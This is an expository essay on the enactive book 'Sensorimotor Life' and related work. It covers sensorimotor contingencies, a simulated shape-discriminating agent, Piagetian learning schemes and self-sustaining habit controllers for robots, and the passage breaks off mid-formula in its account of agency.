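# "Sensorimotor Life" (2017) by Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran and its theory of sensorimotor agency

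## The book's starting point: what a sensorimotor contingency is

*Sensorimotor Life: An Enactive Proposal* (Oxford University Press, 2017) is a book on perception, action and agency by Ezequiel Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran. It argues that perceiving is a skilled activity of a body in its surroundings, and that a network of such skills can make a body an agent with its own norms. All three hold degrees from the University of Sussex and worked in the Basque Country when the book came out. Di Paolo, who began as a nuclear engineer, was at the science foundation Ikerbasque. Buhrmann, who builds simulated agents, and Barandiaran, a philosopher, were at the University of the Basque Country.

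Di Paolo and colleagues want a theory of action and perception without representations, meaning inner states that stand for something and that a system uses in its place. Much of the book develops papers they had already published. Its account of sensorimotor regularities draws mainly on *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran, 2013), which contains the definitions and the computer model described below. Buhrmann and Di Paolo followed it with a conference paper, *Non-representational Sensorimotor Knowledge* (2014).

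Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran set out to repair a theory by the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), O'Regan and Noë proposed that seeing is a way of exploring. They objected to most accounts of vision, in which the brain builds an inner picture of the scene and activity in this picture produces the experience of seeing. Such accounts, they argued, never explain why activity in one part of the cortex should feel like anything, or why it should feel like seeing rather than hearing. On their theory, sensation changes with movement in regular ways, called sensorimotor contingencies, and each sense has its own. Blinking blanks the image on the retina but does not affect hearing, while turning the head changes the delay between a sound's arrival at the two ears. Other contingencies depend on the thing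 perceived. When the eye moves along a straight line, the same receptors stay stimulated. This would hold even if the retina were corrugated or the optic nerve scrambled, so the perceiver can detect straightness from this regularity whatever code the brain uses. Seeing, on this theory, is exercising a practical mastery of such regularities, which the perceiver need not be able to put into words. Visual awareness also requires using that mastery in thought and planning. A driver deep in conversation adjusts to the car ahead without being aware that it is red, and becomes aware of the colour on turning attention to it.

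The enactive approach, the book's other source, holds that minds arise from the activity by which living beings maintain themselves and make sense of their surroundings. *The Enactive Approach* (Di Paolo and Thompson, 2012) bases this view on the idea of autonomy. A living body maintains its own boundary by constantly rebuilding itself, whereas scientists can draw the boundary of a river or a galaxy wherever it suits them. In a cell, the membrane keeps the catalysts of metabolism from drifting away, and metabolism supplies the components that repair the membrane. Di Paolo and Thompson call a system autonomous if its processes form a closed network, each enabling and depending on others, and are precarious, meaning that each would stop without the network's support. Conditions can be better or worse for such a system because they affect whether it continues to exist. When it regulates its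 behaviour accordingly, it is engaged in "sense-making", which is what Di Paolo and Thompson mean by basic cognition. They accept that people also solve abstract problems, but hold that this ability presupposes basic cognition.

O'Regan and Noë's 2001 paper gives the example of a guided missile homing in on an aircraft. If the missile turns left, the image of the target shifts to the right; if it slows down, the image shrinks. Because the guidance system adapts to these changes, O'Regan and Noë credit it with mastery of the contingencies of aircraft tracking. They write that a guidance system that is out of order has lost this mastery, but a few lines later they say it has "a kind of ineffectual mastery". Both statements can hold only if "contingencies" covers more than one thing, and the sensorimotor theory had no terms for distinguishing them. Buhrmann and colleagues found only one phrase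 in the 2001 paper that resembles a definition, the "structure of the rules governing the sensory changes produced by various motor actions", and nothing more explicit in later papers.

The missile also has no stake in hitting anything. O'Regan and Noë concede that mastery makes sense only relative to a purpose. If the same device were bolted down as a fairground ride, it would need to lunge about frighteningly, and mastery would mean something else. In both cases the purpose belongs to whoever installed the machine. The theory did not explain what would make a purpose the perceiver's own, and the philosopher Evan Thompson had already complained in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience* (2005) that it paid too little attention to the autonomy of the experiencing self. The book's second chapter, *Representational pull, enactive escape velocity*, argues that the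 sensorimotor approach needs both an account of mastery that does not rely on representations and a theory of agency. Both first require a definition of what the perceiver masters.

### Four kinds of contingency

Buhrmann and colleagues treat the agent and its surroundings as one dynamical system, a set of quantities whose changes depend on one another. They use five quantities: the state of the environment **e**, the position and configuration of the body **p**, the state of the sensors **s**, the agent's internal state **a** (neural activity, for instance) and the motor command **m**. The body's configuration affects the state of the environment, which acts on the sensors. The sensors modulate the internal state, which produces motor commands, and these move the body, completing the loop. One can draw the boundaries between the five wherever is convenient, as long as one then keeps to them.

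Suppose now that the circle is cut between **a** and **m**, so that the motor command can take any value regardless of what goes on inside the agent. What remains is an "open-loop" relation between movement and sensation, *f*(**s**, **m**) = 0, which in simple cases takes the form

**s** = *g*(**m**).

The local shape of the relation between motor commands and sensation is the partial derivative ∂**s**/∂**m**, the change in sensation that a small change in the motor command would cause with everything else held constant. Buhrmann and colleagues call the whole relation the sensorimotor environment. Two agents with the same body in the same surroundings share it, however differently they behave, and only a change in the body or the surroundings (growth, injury, a new prosthesis) alters it. Their running example is a sponge held between thumb and forefinger. For anyone with such a hand, even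 someone who never squeezes the sponge, closing the grip would increase the pressure on the skin, opening it wider than the sponge would end the sensation of touch, and pressing the fingertips closer together would take more and more effort.

When the loop is closed again, the motor command is no longer free, because the agent's internal state produces it in response to sensation. The sensorimotor habitat is the set of all paths through sensory and motor states that this closed-loop system can generate. Someone holding the sponge might tend to squeeze until the resistance reaches a certain level, let go until the pressure falls to a minimum, and then squeeze again. This rhythm and its two turning points belong to the habitat. Nobody could deduce them from the sensorimotor environment, just as the walls of a room limit what a person can do in it without determining whether she exercises or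 meditates. The corresponding local measure is the total derivative d**s**/d**m** along the path the system takes. It is undefined whenever **m** is not changing, so it can describe only parts of the habitat.

Many common examples of contingencies, such as the line whose image bends as the eye moves off it, belong to the sensorimotor environment. Others need the closed loop. In a sensory substitution experiment by Charles Lenay and his co-workers, people wore on the hand a single light sensor that switched a vibrator on or off. They could judge a lamp's distance only while swinging the arm along an arc that kept the sensor aimed at it. No single movement produces a sensation that reveals the distance. The useful regularity, a fixed relation between the angles of elbow and shoulder, exists only while the person keeps the sensor aimed at the lamp.

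The third kind, a sensorimotor coordination, is defined relative to a task. It is a pattern in the habitat that occurs reliably and contributes to what the agent is doing. If the task is to tell soft sponges from hard ones, the squeezing rhythm works because, by the time resistance is high, the fingers have travelled far into a soft sponge but only a little way into a hard one. Squeezing every sponge by the same distance and attending to the pressure would work equally well. Lightly stroking the surface would not work, however regular the strokes. The same distinction resolves the puzzle about the broken missile. A working missile has coordinations for tracking aircraft, whereas a broken one may still fly in stable patterns that belong to its habitat but do not help with tracking. This clarifies the phrase "ineffectual mastery" but does not settle whose task the tracking is.

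The fourth is an organization of several coordinations that the agent regularly uses because it has proved preferable by some norm, such as speed, accuracy or economy of effort. The 2013 paper calls this a "sensorimotor strategy" and later work calls it a sensorimotor scheme. For example, a worker who sorts thousands of sponges a day has to decide how often to squeeze each one, and whether a second squeeze is worth the time. Buhrmann and colleagues also point to people born blind with cataracts who gain sight after an operation. They soon have much the same sensorimotor environment, habitat and coordinations as anyone else, yet for a long time they must think about what others see at a glance. The difference is in how their coordinations are organized, and words like "mastery" and "skill" apply at this level. Buhrmann and colleagues take the norms for granted. They say their account is compatible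 with norms that come from evolution, feedback control or the self-maintenance of living things, and they leave the choice to theories of agency.

One merit of the scheme is that it turns movement into something to explain. Sensorimotor theorists had said that squeezing partly constitutes the softness of a sponge and stroking the smoothness of a table, and had then simply supplied the right movement for each case. Buhrmann and colleagues ask why people do not stroke the sponge and squeeze the table. An answer has to refer to the way sensation guides movement, which is what the last three kinds describe and the first leaves out. (The same point divides them from ecological psychology, which looks for what perceivers need in the structure of the environment.)

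Researchers rarely know the equations that govern a real creature, but the definitions do not require them. In one study that the 2013 paper cites, experimenters drove the legs of a four-legged robot from outside and measured how information passed between its motors and sensors on different floors, in effect estimating its sensorimotor environment statistically. The control engineers Angulo and Acevedo-Valle took up all four kinds of sensorimotor contingency in *On Dynamical Systems for Sensorimotor Contingencies*. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, notes that usage has shifted since 2013 and works mainly with two terms, "constraints" that follow from physical law and "habits" that an agent produces over time. Pak's habits are regularities of the closed loop in general, a wider class than the self-sustaining habits on which the book's account of agency relies.

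### A simulated agent that tells two shapes apart

To try out the definitions, Buhrmann and colleagues built an agent so simple that they could analyse it almost completely. It moves left or right along a circular track one unit long, at no more than one unit per second. Two bell-shaped bumps stand at random positions on the track, each with the profile

*E*(*p*) = *h* · exp(−(*p* − *x*)² / 2*w*²),

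where *x* is the position of the peak, *h* the height and *w* the distance from the peak to the steepest point. The narrow bump has a *w* of 0.03 and the wide one 0.08. Their height varies from trial to trial but is the same for both within a trial, so it gives nothing away. The agent's task is to go to the narrow bump and stay near its peak, and to leave the wide one.

Its one sensor registers how close the surface directly ahead is, rather as a blind person might feel out a shape with the tip of a cane. No single reading can settle which bump it is facing. The rate at which the reading changes feeds a network of two artificial neurons. The first also receives its own output and drives the second, whose output sets the agent's velocity. Each neuron's activation *y* follows a standard equation,

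τᵢ d*y*ᵢ/d*t* = −*y*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ σ(*y*ⱼ + θⱼ),

with the sensory signal added for the first neuron. Put in words, activation decays at a speed that the time constant τ sets, while weighted signals from the neurons push it up or down (σ is an S-shaped function and θ a bias). An evolutionary algorithm found the weights and the other parameters. It scored each candidate network by the agent's distance from the narrow peak in the last two seconds of a ten-second trial, averaged over 100 trials.

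The best evolved agent approaches both bumps in the same way, at a constant velocity. It begins to swing back and forth at the narrow bump, moves slowly towards the peak and settles close to it with smaller swings, but it moves away from the wide bump.

The sensorimotor environment explains part of this. Because the network receives a rate of change, its input is proportional to the slope of the bump under the sensor multiplied by the agent's velocity. Plotted against position and velocity, the input forms a smooth surface with two peaks and two troughs, and its value stays the same if position and velocity both change sign. When the bumps are equally high, the narrow one is about 2.7 times as steep at its steepest point, so it produces correspondingly stronger signals. Buhrmann and colleagues predicted from the symmetry that an agent with left and right exchanged would still tell the bumps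 apart, but on the opposite flank, and a test confirmed this. But the two surfaces have the same shape and differ only in how flat they are, which does not explain why the agent stays at one bump and leaves the other.

The network's response explains this. Buhrmann and colleagues held the sensory input fixed at one value after another and worked out where the network would settle given enough time. They found just two of these resting states, called attractors because the system tends towards them. One corresponds to a velocity of about 0.6 and the other to about −0.2, a slower movement in the opposite direction. A reading that falls fast enough draws the network towards 0.6, and one that rises fast enough draws it towards −0.2. Over a band of inputs in between, both attractors exist, and the network's current state determines which one it approaches.

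No attractor has a velocity of zero, so the agent cannot stop at a peak. It can stay near one only by switching between the two velocities, and on the narrow bump its own movement causes the switches. When forward movement leads uphill, the reading rises and the network's output shifts towards −0.2. As the agent backs away, the reading falls and the output shifts back towards 0.6. Because the forward velocity is larger, this alternation gradually carries the agent towards the peak. On the wide bump, the gentler slope changes the size of the regions of position and velocity in which each attractor dominates. The initial approach then carries the agent less far through the first region, so it settles into one attractor before the alternation can start, and it travels away.

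During the alternation the network never reaches either attractor, because each moves out of range as the input changes. With its input frozen, the network has only resting states and does not oscillate. The stable oscillation exists only in the loop of network, body and bump, so nobody could find this coordination by examining the "brain" alone. The departure from the wide bump is also a coordination, since it occurs reliably and serves the task, though it is a passing movement rather than a stable cycle. When Buhrmann and colleagues tested the agent on bumps of many other sizes, it sorted them into two clear classes, though not strictly by width. The taller the bumps were, the wider they could be and still attract it. The boundary seems to follow steepness more closely, as one would expect of an agent that senses only slope times speed.

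The model illustrates three of the four kinds. Buhrmann and colleagues say that the task is too simple for the fourth, the scheme, which would require more shapes, more possible actions and some norm for choosing among them. But they had introduced the scheme to make sense of mastery, which O'Regan and Noë said perceiving consists in. Their analysis therefore explains in detail how a coordination works but gives no worked example of mastery. The programmers also set the simulation's only standard of success, distance from the narrow peak, just as the people who launch the missile set its target.

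### The argument against representations

Buhrmann and colleagues use this agent to address a dispute about human perception. Someone who looks at a solid object takes its far side to be solid too, although she cannot see it. If perceiving is the mastery of contingencies, then contingencies she is not currently acting on, such as what she would see if she walked round the object, somehow contribute to what she perceives now. Some philosophers infer that she must draw on stored knowledge, while others, such as Daniel Hutto, would stop explaining perception in terms of knowledge altogether.

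In their 2013 paper, Buhrmann and colleagues say the first camp assumes that only what is present here and now can have a direct effect, and that anything else must therefore have a stand-in inside the head. The agent is their counterexample to the first assumption. Its state at any moment is the product of its history, and the attractors it is not currently approaching still limit where it can go next. Past and possible events therefore affect the present without any record or forecast of them. The network's connection weights don't contain the regularities that govern the agent's behaviour either, since these depend on the body and the bump as much as on the network. If that holds generally, acquiring a skill means shaping such tendencies, and mastery is a growing sensitivity to them. Buhrmann and colleagues do not claim to have resolved the dispute, and they take no position on whether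 the sensorimotor approach is better than its rivals.

The argument succeeds as a proof of possibility. It explains how an agent can make one discrimination that seems to require a comparison with stored shapes without making any such comparison. The stronger claim, that nothing in the agent's network represents the contingencies, depends on what counts as a representation. In the middle band of inputs, the first neuron's state preserves a trace of what has just happened, and this trace determines which way the agent goes. Under a broad definition, the trace could count as a representation of the recent past. Christoph Adami and co-authors at Michigan State University, who also evolved small networks, use information theory to define representation as an internal model that can guide behaviour even when sensory information is missing. They give a measure for it and argue that we should expect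 evolution to produce it. Buhrmann and colleagues do not apply such a measure to their agent. They show that the regularities are not located in the network, but they do not rule out that the network carries information about the bumps.

The task also favors their conclusion, because the agent is in contact with a bump whenever it has to decide about it and never has to act on something it cannot sense. The model therefore leaves out cases like the far side of a solid object, where the dispute about human perception is sharpest. An attractor that the network is not approaching affects what the agent does next, but a two-neuron network cannot show whether a tendency of this kind could make up a person's sense that an object has a back.

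It is also unclear how guiding movement relates to seeing. Andy Clark's *Visual experience and motor action* (2001) draws on the work of the neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale, who argue that what people consciously see is largely separate from the processes that steer their movements from moment to moment. If they are right, a model of steering may explain how a hand finds a cup without explaining how the cup looks. O'Regan and Noë themselves hold that awareness depends on thought and planning, which the simulated agent lacks.

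Evidence from animals supports the link between perception and action more strongly than it supports the absence of representations. Pak, who is sympathetic to the sensorimotor approach, notes that some neurons' responses to a visual stimulus depend on where it lies relative to the animal's arm or to a tool in its hand. Pak also cites an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein in which kittens that moved about by themselves learned to recognize the edge of a visual cliff, while kittens that saw much the same scenes while being moved passively did not. These findings are compatible with the view that the brain represents the world in terms of possible actions. Pak reports that artificial agents optimized for a task converge on action-specific representations of sensory information, and calls the case against the traditional view "not yet conclusive".

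## How schemes are learned and how habits sustain themselves

If perceiving is exercising a skill, a person can perceive only what she already has the skill to deal with, so it is hard to see how she could learn to perceive anything new. The puzzle goes back to Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates proposes to investigate what virtue is while admitting that he does not know. Meno asks how they can search for something they know nothing about, or recognize it if they find it. The philosopher Adina Roskies has used a version of the puzzle against theories that tie perception to understanding. She argues that because people do learn to perceive new things, some of their experience must go beyond what they understand.

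Sensorimotor theorists had relied on perceptual learning without explaining it, as Di Paolo, Barandiaran and colleagues (2014) admit in *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach*. They start from the philosopher Marjorie Grene's suggestion that understanding comes in degrees, from what people can put into words down to what they can only do, so a learner never has to start from nothing. To explain how a partial skill improves, they use the dynamical terms of the 2013 paper to restate the work of Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who traced children's reasoning back to the movements of infancy.

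### A cycle that closes on itself

Piaget described learning as an interplay of two processes. A newborn takes the breast into a suckling scheme she already has, which Piaget called assimilation, and she adjusts her suckling to its size and shape, which he called accommodation. Equilibration is his name for the way schemes regain stability through both. Suckling (A) meets the breast (A′) and leads to swallowing (B), which meets the milk (B′) and leads to breathing (C), which meets the air (C′), and then the baby suckles again. Di Paolo and colleagues write such a scheme as

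A × A′ → B × B′ → C × C′ → A × A′.

A plain letter stands for a class of sensorimotor coordinations, and a primed letter for the class of events in the environment that accompany them. Each arrow leads to the next pair, not just to the agent's next action as in Piaget's notation, because neither the body nor its surroundings alone determines what happens next.

Let *a* be a stretch of movement and sensation in class A, and *a′* the accompanying events in A′. A assimilates A′ if two conditions hold. The stability condition is that *a* and *a′* keep each other within A and A′ while the stage lasts. The transition condition is that every such pair leads to some *b* in B together with some *b′* in B′. The members of a class need not look alike, since they are grouped only by the part they play in completing the cycle. Each stage must also be metastable, which means that it holds for a while and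 then gives way to the next.

Bouncing a ball shows how a cycle can fail. Let A be pushing the ball down, B waiting with the hand ready, and C absorbing the ball's impact. A gust of wind or a slightly weaker push makes no difference as long as the cycle still closes. If the player switches to a much heavier ball, her usual push is too weak, and the pushing itself no longer works. This is an obstacle, a failure of the stability condition. If she takes her old ball to a sloping floor, she can push it exactly as before, but the ball does not return to the same place. This is a lacuna, a failure of the transition condition, in which the coordination still works but does not lead to the next stage.

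Suppose that on the slope she tries stepping sideways while she waits (*b*₁), which brings her hand to where the ball now rises (*b*₁′), so that she can absorb the impact as usual. She has accommodated the slope. The class B grows to B₁ = B ∪ {*b*₁}, B′ grows in the same way, and the cycle becomes

A × A′ → B₁ × B₁′ → C × C′ → A × A′.

With practice, a variant can also become a separate scheme, as bottle-feeding does from breastfeeding, and the old scheme may change as the new one stabilizes. Nobody reaches the ideal of a scheme that no obstacle or lacuna could upset, so Di Paolo and colleagues equate mastery with a *sufficiently* equilibrated scheme, one that has accommodated most of the disturbances that regularly occur. The 2013 model had no worked example of mastery, and this definition at least supplies a criterion.

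The distinction between an obstacle and a lacuna is less firm than the definitions suggest, because it depends on how an activity is divided into stages. Di Paolo and colleagues acknowledge that this division has to come from outside the formalism, based on what the agent or an observer finds meaningfully distinct. If pushing and waiting counted as a single stage, the sloping floor would violate the stability condition and be an obstacle rather than a lacuna. Neither term identifies a cause, since a tired arm can disrupt the push in much the same way as a heavy ball.

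### Evidence from inverting goggles

Di Paolo and colleagues cite as evidence experiments by the psychologist Ivo Kohler, in which people wore goggles that inverted or distorted their view for long periods. At first, objects seemed to move in unexpected ways and even solid ones looked rubbery. Skills involving touch or whole-body movement recovered first. Walking and reaching became almost perfect while the wearers still judged that the world looked wrong. Vision then recovered piecemeal. A wearer might see a passing car in the right place, moving in the right direction, but with the letters on its number plate still reversed. Deliberate strategies for correcting fast grasping movements did not last, and wearers improved through repeated, more or less random attempts to reach. Kohler wrote of perceptual "habits" and their re-formation. Di Paolo and colleagues identify these habits with schemes,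 each of which has to regain its balance separately before the world as a whole looks coherent again.

Klein (2007), in *Kicking the Kohler habit*, argues against the common enactivist claim that Kohler's experiments show vision turning upright just as sensorimotor skill returns. He adds that Linden and co-authors later found that vision re-inverts, if at all, at a different time than enactivists predict. Di Paolo and colleagues do not discuss Klein's paper. Their reading escapes part of the criticism, because they treat seeing as many separate skills and expect these to recover at different times. But this also makes their account harder to test. Unless they specify in advance which skill goes with which change in how things look, they can explain any lag of vision behind behaviour by saying that some visual skill has yet to recover.

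In *Through the inverting glass*, Degenaar reports on wearing glasses that swap left and right. Degenaar traces the dispute to the habit of thinking of vision as an image that must be either inverted or upright, and argues that a finer description of how sensation changes with movement could resolve it. The report is one wearer's testimony, but it points to the kind of detail that a test would need.

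A motor learning study by Kostrubiec and co-authors, which Di Paolo and colleagues also cite, bears more directly on equilibration. People who already had a movement pattern similar to the one they were learning shifted the old pattern towards it in small steps. For people without a similar pattern, the repertoire changed abruptly and a new pattern appeared. This is roughly what we would expect if learning always starts from existing schemes.

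### Randomness and outside standards

Di Paolo and colleagues claim that accommodation always involves some randomness. Their argument starts from a fully equilibrated scheme, whose classes contain every course of events from which the cycle still closes. A disturbance is then, by definition, an event from which the agent can recover only by luck, unless something about the agent or its surroundings changes, such as the strength of a neural connection. If the agent had a sure method of finding the right change, the cycle would have been bound to close, and the event would not have been a disturbance. The agent must therefore search blindly to some extent.

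Much of this follows from the definition. If the player with the heavy ball notices its low bounce and pushes harder, and this works every time, most people would say she has adjusted her skill, but on the strict definition there was nothing to adjust to. Similarly, a machine that changed its own connections by a fixed rule in a fully predictable setting could never accommodate anything, even if it gained new abilities. Di Paolo and colleagues also give a weaker version, in which the variation need only be partly independent of the agent's previous state. This is more plausible, because new behaviour requires some variation that the existing scheme does not determine, such as the aimless "motor babbling" of infants. They grant that random search is inefficient in situations that resemble familiar ones, where a learner can make use of how she fails. The random reaching of Kohler's wearers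 illustrates the weaker claim but cannot show that randomness is always necessary.

Di Paolo and colleagues also argue that open-ended learning requires an agent to have some standards of success of its own. To learn, an agent must register that an attempt has failed and that a new one is better. They accept that some standards for this come from outside, as when a teacher corrects an apprentice. In their view, though, an agent that relied *only* on such standards could learn only what the designer of those standards had considered. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the related argument that current AI models, including large language models, depend on external signals to evaluate their outputs and have no standards of success of their own.

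However, where a standard comes from is a separate question from how much an agent can learn under it. A program that checks mathematical proofs applies one fixed standard, yet it will accept proofs that nobody foresaw. An outside standard limits learning to what its designer *values*, but that may include far more than the designer has imagined. The argument is stronger where the standard stops applying, as when a player rewarded for bouncing a ball begins to juggle. On the Piagetian account, juggling has its own condition of success, which is that the cycle of throws and catches closes, so an agent gains new standards as its repertoire grows. Closure separates a juggler who keeps going from one who drops the balls, but it ranks two successful jugglers only by how much disturbance each can absorb.

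Di Paolo and colleagues call their account an outline. They do not say what mechanisms in the nervous system would make the changes, and they analyse one scheme at a time, although a person has a vast number of schemes that can interfere with one another. They suspect that having many schemes also affects perception. Two animals might feed in exactly the same way, yet the one with many other skills might perceive the food more richly.

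### A robot controlled by its own past

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, model how a pattern of behaviour can keep itself going. They compare habits to footpaths across a field. Walkers wear down the grass, and a worn path attracts more walkers, while an unused one grows over. They designed a robot controller to work like the grass, with no simulated neurons, list of stimuli and responses, or reward.

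The controller stores the robot's past as "nodes". Each node records a position **p** (the state of all sensors and motors at one moment, scaled to run from 0 to 1), a velocity **v** (how that state was changing) and a weight *w*, which starts at 0. If the robot is now in state **x**, a node's closeness *c* and its weight factor ω are

*c* = 2 / (1 + exp(1000 ‖**p** − **x**‖²)),  ω = 2 / (1 + exp(−0.0025 *w*)).

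The product ω*c* is the node's influence. The motor state **μ** then changes at the rate

d**μ**/d*t* = Σ ω*c* [**v** + Γ(**p** − **x**, **v**)]ₘ / Σ ω*c*,

where the subscript m means that only the motor components count, because the controller cannot set its own sensors. The term **v** pushes the robot to move as it moved before. Γ pulls it back towards the familiar state **p**, leaving out any part of the pull that runs parallel to **v** and would interfere with the push. Meanwhile each weight follows

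d*w*/d*t* = −1 + 10*c*,

so a node steadily fades unless the robot comes back to its neighbourhood. The controller adds a new node only where the total influence of existing nodes is below 1, and it waits 10 time units before using it. Without this delay, the robot's most recent movements would drown out its older ones.

As an illustration, take a robot with one motor and one sensor, both currently at 0.50, and two nodes nearby:

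| | Node 1 | Node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position (motor, sensor) | (0.50, 0.52) | (0.45, 0.50) |
| Velocity (motor, sensor) | (0.10, 0) | (0, 0.10) |
| Weight *w* | 0 | 400 |
| Closeness *c* | 0.803 | 0.152 |
| Weight factor ω | 1.000 | 1.462 |
| Influence ω*c* | 0.803 | 0.222 |

Node 1 pushes the motor value up at a rate of 0.10. Node 2 has no motor velocity but pulls the motor towards its own position, 0.05 lower. The weighted average is (0.803 × 0.10 − 0.222 × 0.05) / 1.025 ≈ 0.068, so after a tenth of a time unit the motor has moved from 0.500 to about 0.507. In that time node 1 gains about 0.7 in weight and node 2 about 0.05. Any node more than about 0.054 away from the current state loses weight. Since the total influence is just above 1, the controller adds no new node. If the robot never returned to node 1, the node's weight factor would fall from 1 to about 0.15 after 1,000 time units.

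The first robot moved along a line with a lamp at position 0 and one light sensor, whose reading was 1/(1 + *x*²) at position *x*. It started at −2.5, and for 20 time units Egbert and Barandiaran drove its motor with the signal cos(*t*/2)/2, which swung it back and forth on one side of the lamp. They then let the nodes control the motor. The robot kept swinging with roughly the same rhythm, range and distance from the lamp. When they moved it back to its starting point at time 35, it soon recovered the pattern. This shows imprinting but hardly tests self-maintenance, because nodes barely fade in such a short run. The controller also cannot learn some patterns, such as swinging widely for ten seconds and then narrowly for ten, because nothing in the robot's sensorimotor state would indicate when to switch.

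The second robot had two wheels and two light sensors, and moved in a square arena four units wide with a lamp in the middle. For the first 100 time units, a simple hand-written rule drove it. Under one rule, light on either side slowed the wheel on that side, which turned the robot towards the lamp. A variant added a wiggle, and a third rule crossed the connections so that the robot turned away. Egbert and Barandiaran moved the robot to a random place every 50 time units, both during training and afterwards. Once its nodes had taken over, a robot trained to approach the lamp still tended to approach it, one trained to avoid it kept away, and those that had learned to wiggle still wiggled. The behaviour the nodes produced kept bringing the robot back to them, so the patterns lasted longer than unvisited nodes would have. Egbert and Barandiaran therefore call these patterns the first clear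 habits in the model.

In the last experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran did not train the robot. They filled its controller with 5,000 nodes laid out along 100 random walks, then ran trials of 100 time units from random starting points. By the end of each trial, the robot had settled into a repeated movement. They sorted these movements by eye into five kinds, one of which was a square with rounded corners around the lamp. All five kept the robot within a fixed range of distances from the lamp, though robots with other random nodes developed habits of staying away from it. Not every habit lasted. One robot turned in tight loops that drifted a little closer to the lamp each time, until it reached a region where other nodes controlled its movement.

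These results show that a habit can form and persist without any reward, and that its shape depends on the body and surroundings as well as the controller. They do not explain why repetition should strengthen behaviour, because Egbert and Barandiaran wrote that into the equation for the weights. The random nodes stand in for whatever starts habits in a child, such as reflexes or a parent's help. The model also lacks most of what the Piagetian account requires. The controller does not detect failure, and it does not favour habits that are good for the robot over bad ones. Egbert and Barandiaran present the model as a proof of concept. They expect habits to be harder to sustain in robots with many more sensors and motors, because such robots would return to familiar states less often.

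### Later versions

In the 2014 model, a faded node loses influence only when stronger nodes are nearby. Because the formula takes an average, an isolated node would guide the robot as firmly as ever. Egbert and Barandiaran made nodes disappear entirely in *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022). Each node starts with a weight of 1,000 and loses 5 per time unit, so it disappears after 200 time units without a visit. The robot now moves at random where it has no relevant past experience.

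Egbert and Barandiaran used this version to ask how a robot's senses shape its habits. A source of light and sound circled in the arena. "Visual" robots sensed its distance and direction, while "auditory" robots sensed how fast it was approaching or receding, as with the changing pitch of a passing siren. Some robots soon settled permanently into one pattern, but others built up a repertoire. One visual robot acquired a habit at around time 250, dropped it, and took it up again at around 1,250. They compared 50 runs of each kind and found that motor activity was more similar between robots with the same sense than between robots with different senses. Without self-reinforcement, all the robots would have moved at random and the groups would not have differed. The robots' sensorimotor contingencies had therefore shaped their habits, although no part of the controller described those contingencies.

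Egbert and Barandiaran conclude that such robots have problems of their own, since a habit must be performed to persist, whereas a self-driving car solves only its passenger's problem. They also deny that nodes are representations, because a node has no use apart from the behaviour it helps to produce and no other part of the system reads it. This is reasonable if "representation" is defined narrowly. But *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* also describes the nodes as records and refers to the robot's "memories" of earlier trajectories. On a broad definition, a stored list of past states that the controller compares with the present one is a much clearer case of representation than the passing trace in the two-neuron agent of 2013.

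None of these robots could do a task that someone else had set. Woolford and Egbert (2022), in *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, came closer by linking several habit controllers into a network that resembles a Piagetian scheme. Only one controller is active at a time, and another takes over when the robot's sensorimotor state enters a specified region. The network in effect uses the transition condition as a learning rule. It strengthens what a controller has just done if the next controller then completes its own stage as usual, and inhibits it if the next controller fails.

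Their robot slid left and right beneath falling objects, which it detected with seven sensors. It had to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Over 64 runs, robots caught 37 percent of the first 20 circles and avoided 76 percent of the first 20 diamonds, mostly because missing an object is easy. Both figures passed 90 percent within 200 descents and reached 97 and 99 percent by the end of the runs. Most robots moved to a set position relative to the object, swept their sensors across it and then stayed under it or left. Simulated agents that the computer scientist Randall Beer had evolved for the same task used a similar strategy.

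Woolford and Egbert arranged the robot's world so that mistakes would disrupt its cycle, and gave it no score. A circle that the robot caught reappeared 100 units up, and one that it missed reappeared 300 units up. For diamonds they reversed the distances. After a wrong response, the object stayed out of sight for too long, the next unit failed to finish on time, and the network inhibited the behaviour that had led there. When they swapped the properties of the two shapes, robots learned to catch diamonds and avoid circles. Woolford and Egbert had also fixed the five units, the links between them and the conditions for each handover, but the robot had to discover that the difference between the shapes mattered and how to move to tell them apart.

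Woolford and Egbert acknowledge that the robot's internal standard plays the same role in this experiment as an external one would, but they reply that the network would still develop habits of some kind in a world that nobody had arranged. They also point out that the robot is rigid, because it can change its behaviour only after a disruption has occurred. A person might get used to the longer wait and stop treating it as a disturbance, or learn to anticipate it, and Piaget described both responses. The network's structure stays as Woolford and Egbert designed it, and the next step they propose is a version in which self-maintaining structures also form at the level of the network.

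## What makes a body an agent, and what acting feels like

The missile and most of the simulated agents worked to standards that other people had set, and none of the models explained how an agent could have standards of its own. The fifth chapter of *Sensorimotor Life* is titled *The missing theory of agency*, and the sixth proposes one. Woolford and Egbert note in their summary of the book that the proposal rests on a definition Barandiaran and Di Paolo had worked out earlier with Marieke Rohde.

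### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, start from ordinary usage, in which an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in some environment. They object that existing definitions use the difficult words without explaining them. In a standard AI textbook, for instance, an agent is anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors, which leaves "acting" undefined. They propose three conditions instead.

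Individuality means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A table, a lamp and a computer, by contrast, form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer, itself an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues reject the idea that the agent is whichever side supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. They also doubt that statistics can identify the side with more influence. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way after the first split second, yet only the diver acts. Their own answer is that an agent sometimes changes the conditions of the interaction.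 With *S* for the state of the system and *E* for that of the environment, they write

d*S*/d*t* = *F*_Q(*S*, *E*),  d*E*/d*t* = *G*_Q(*S*, *E*),  Δ*p* = *H*_T(*S*), where *p* belongs to *Q*.

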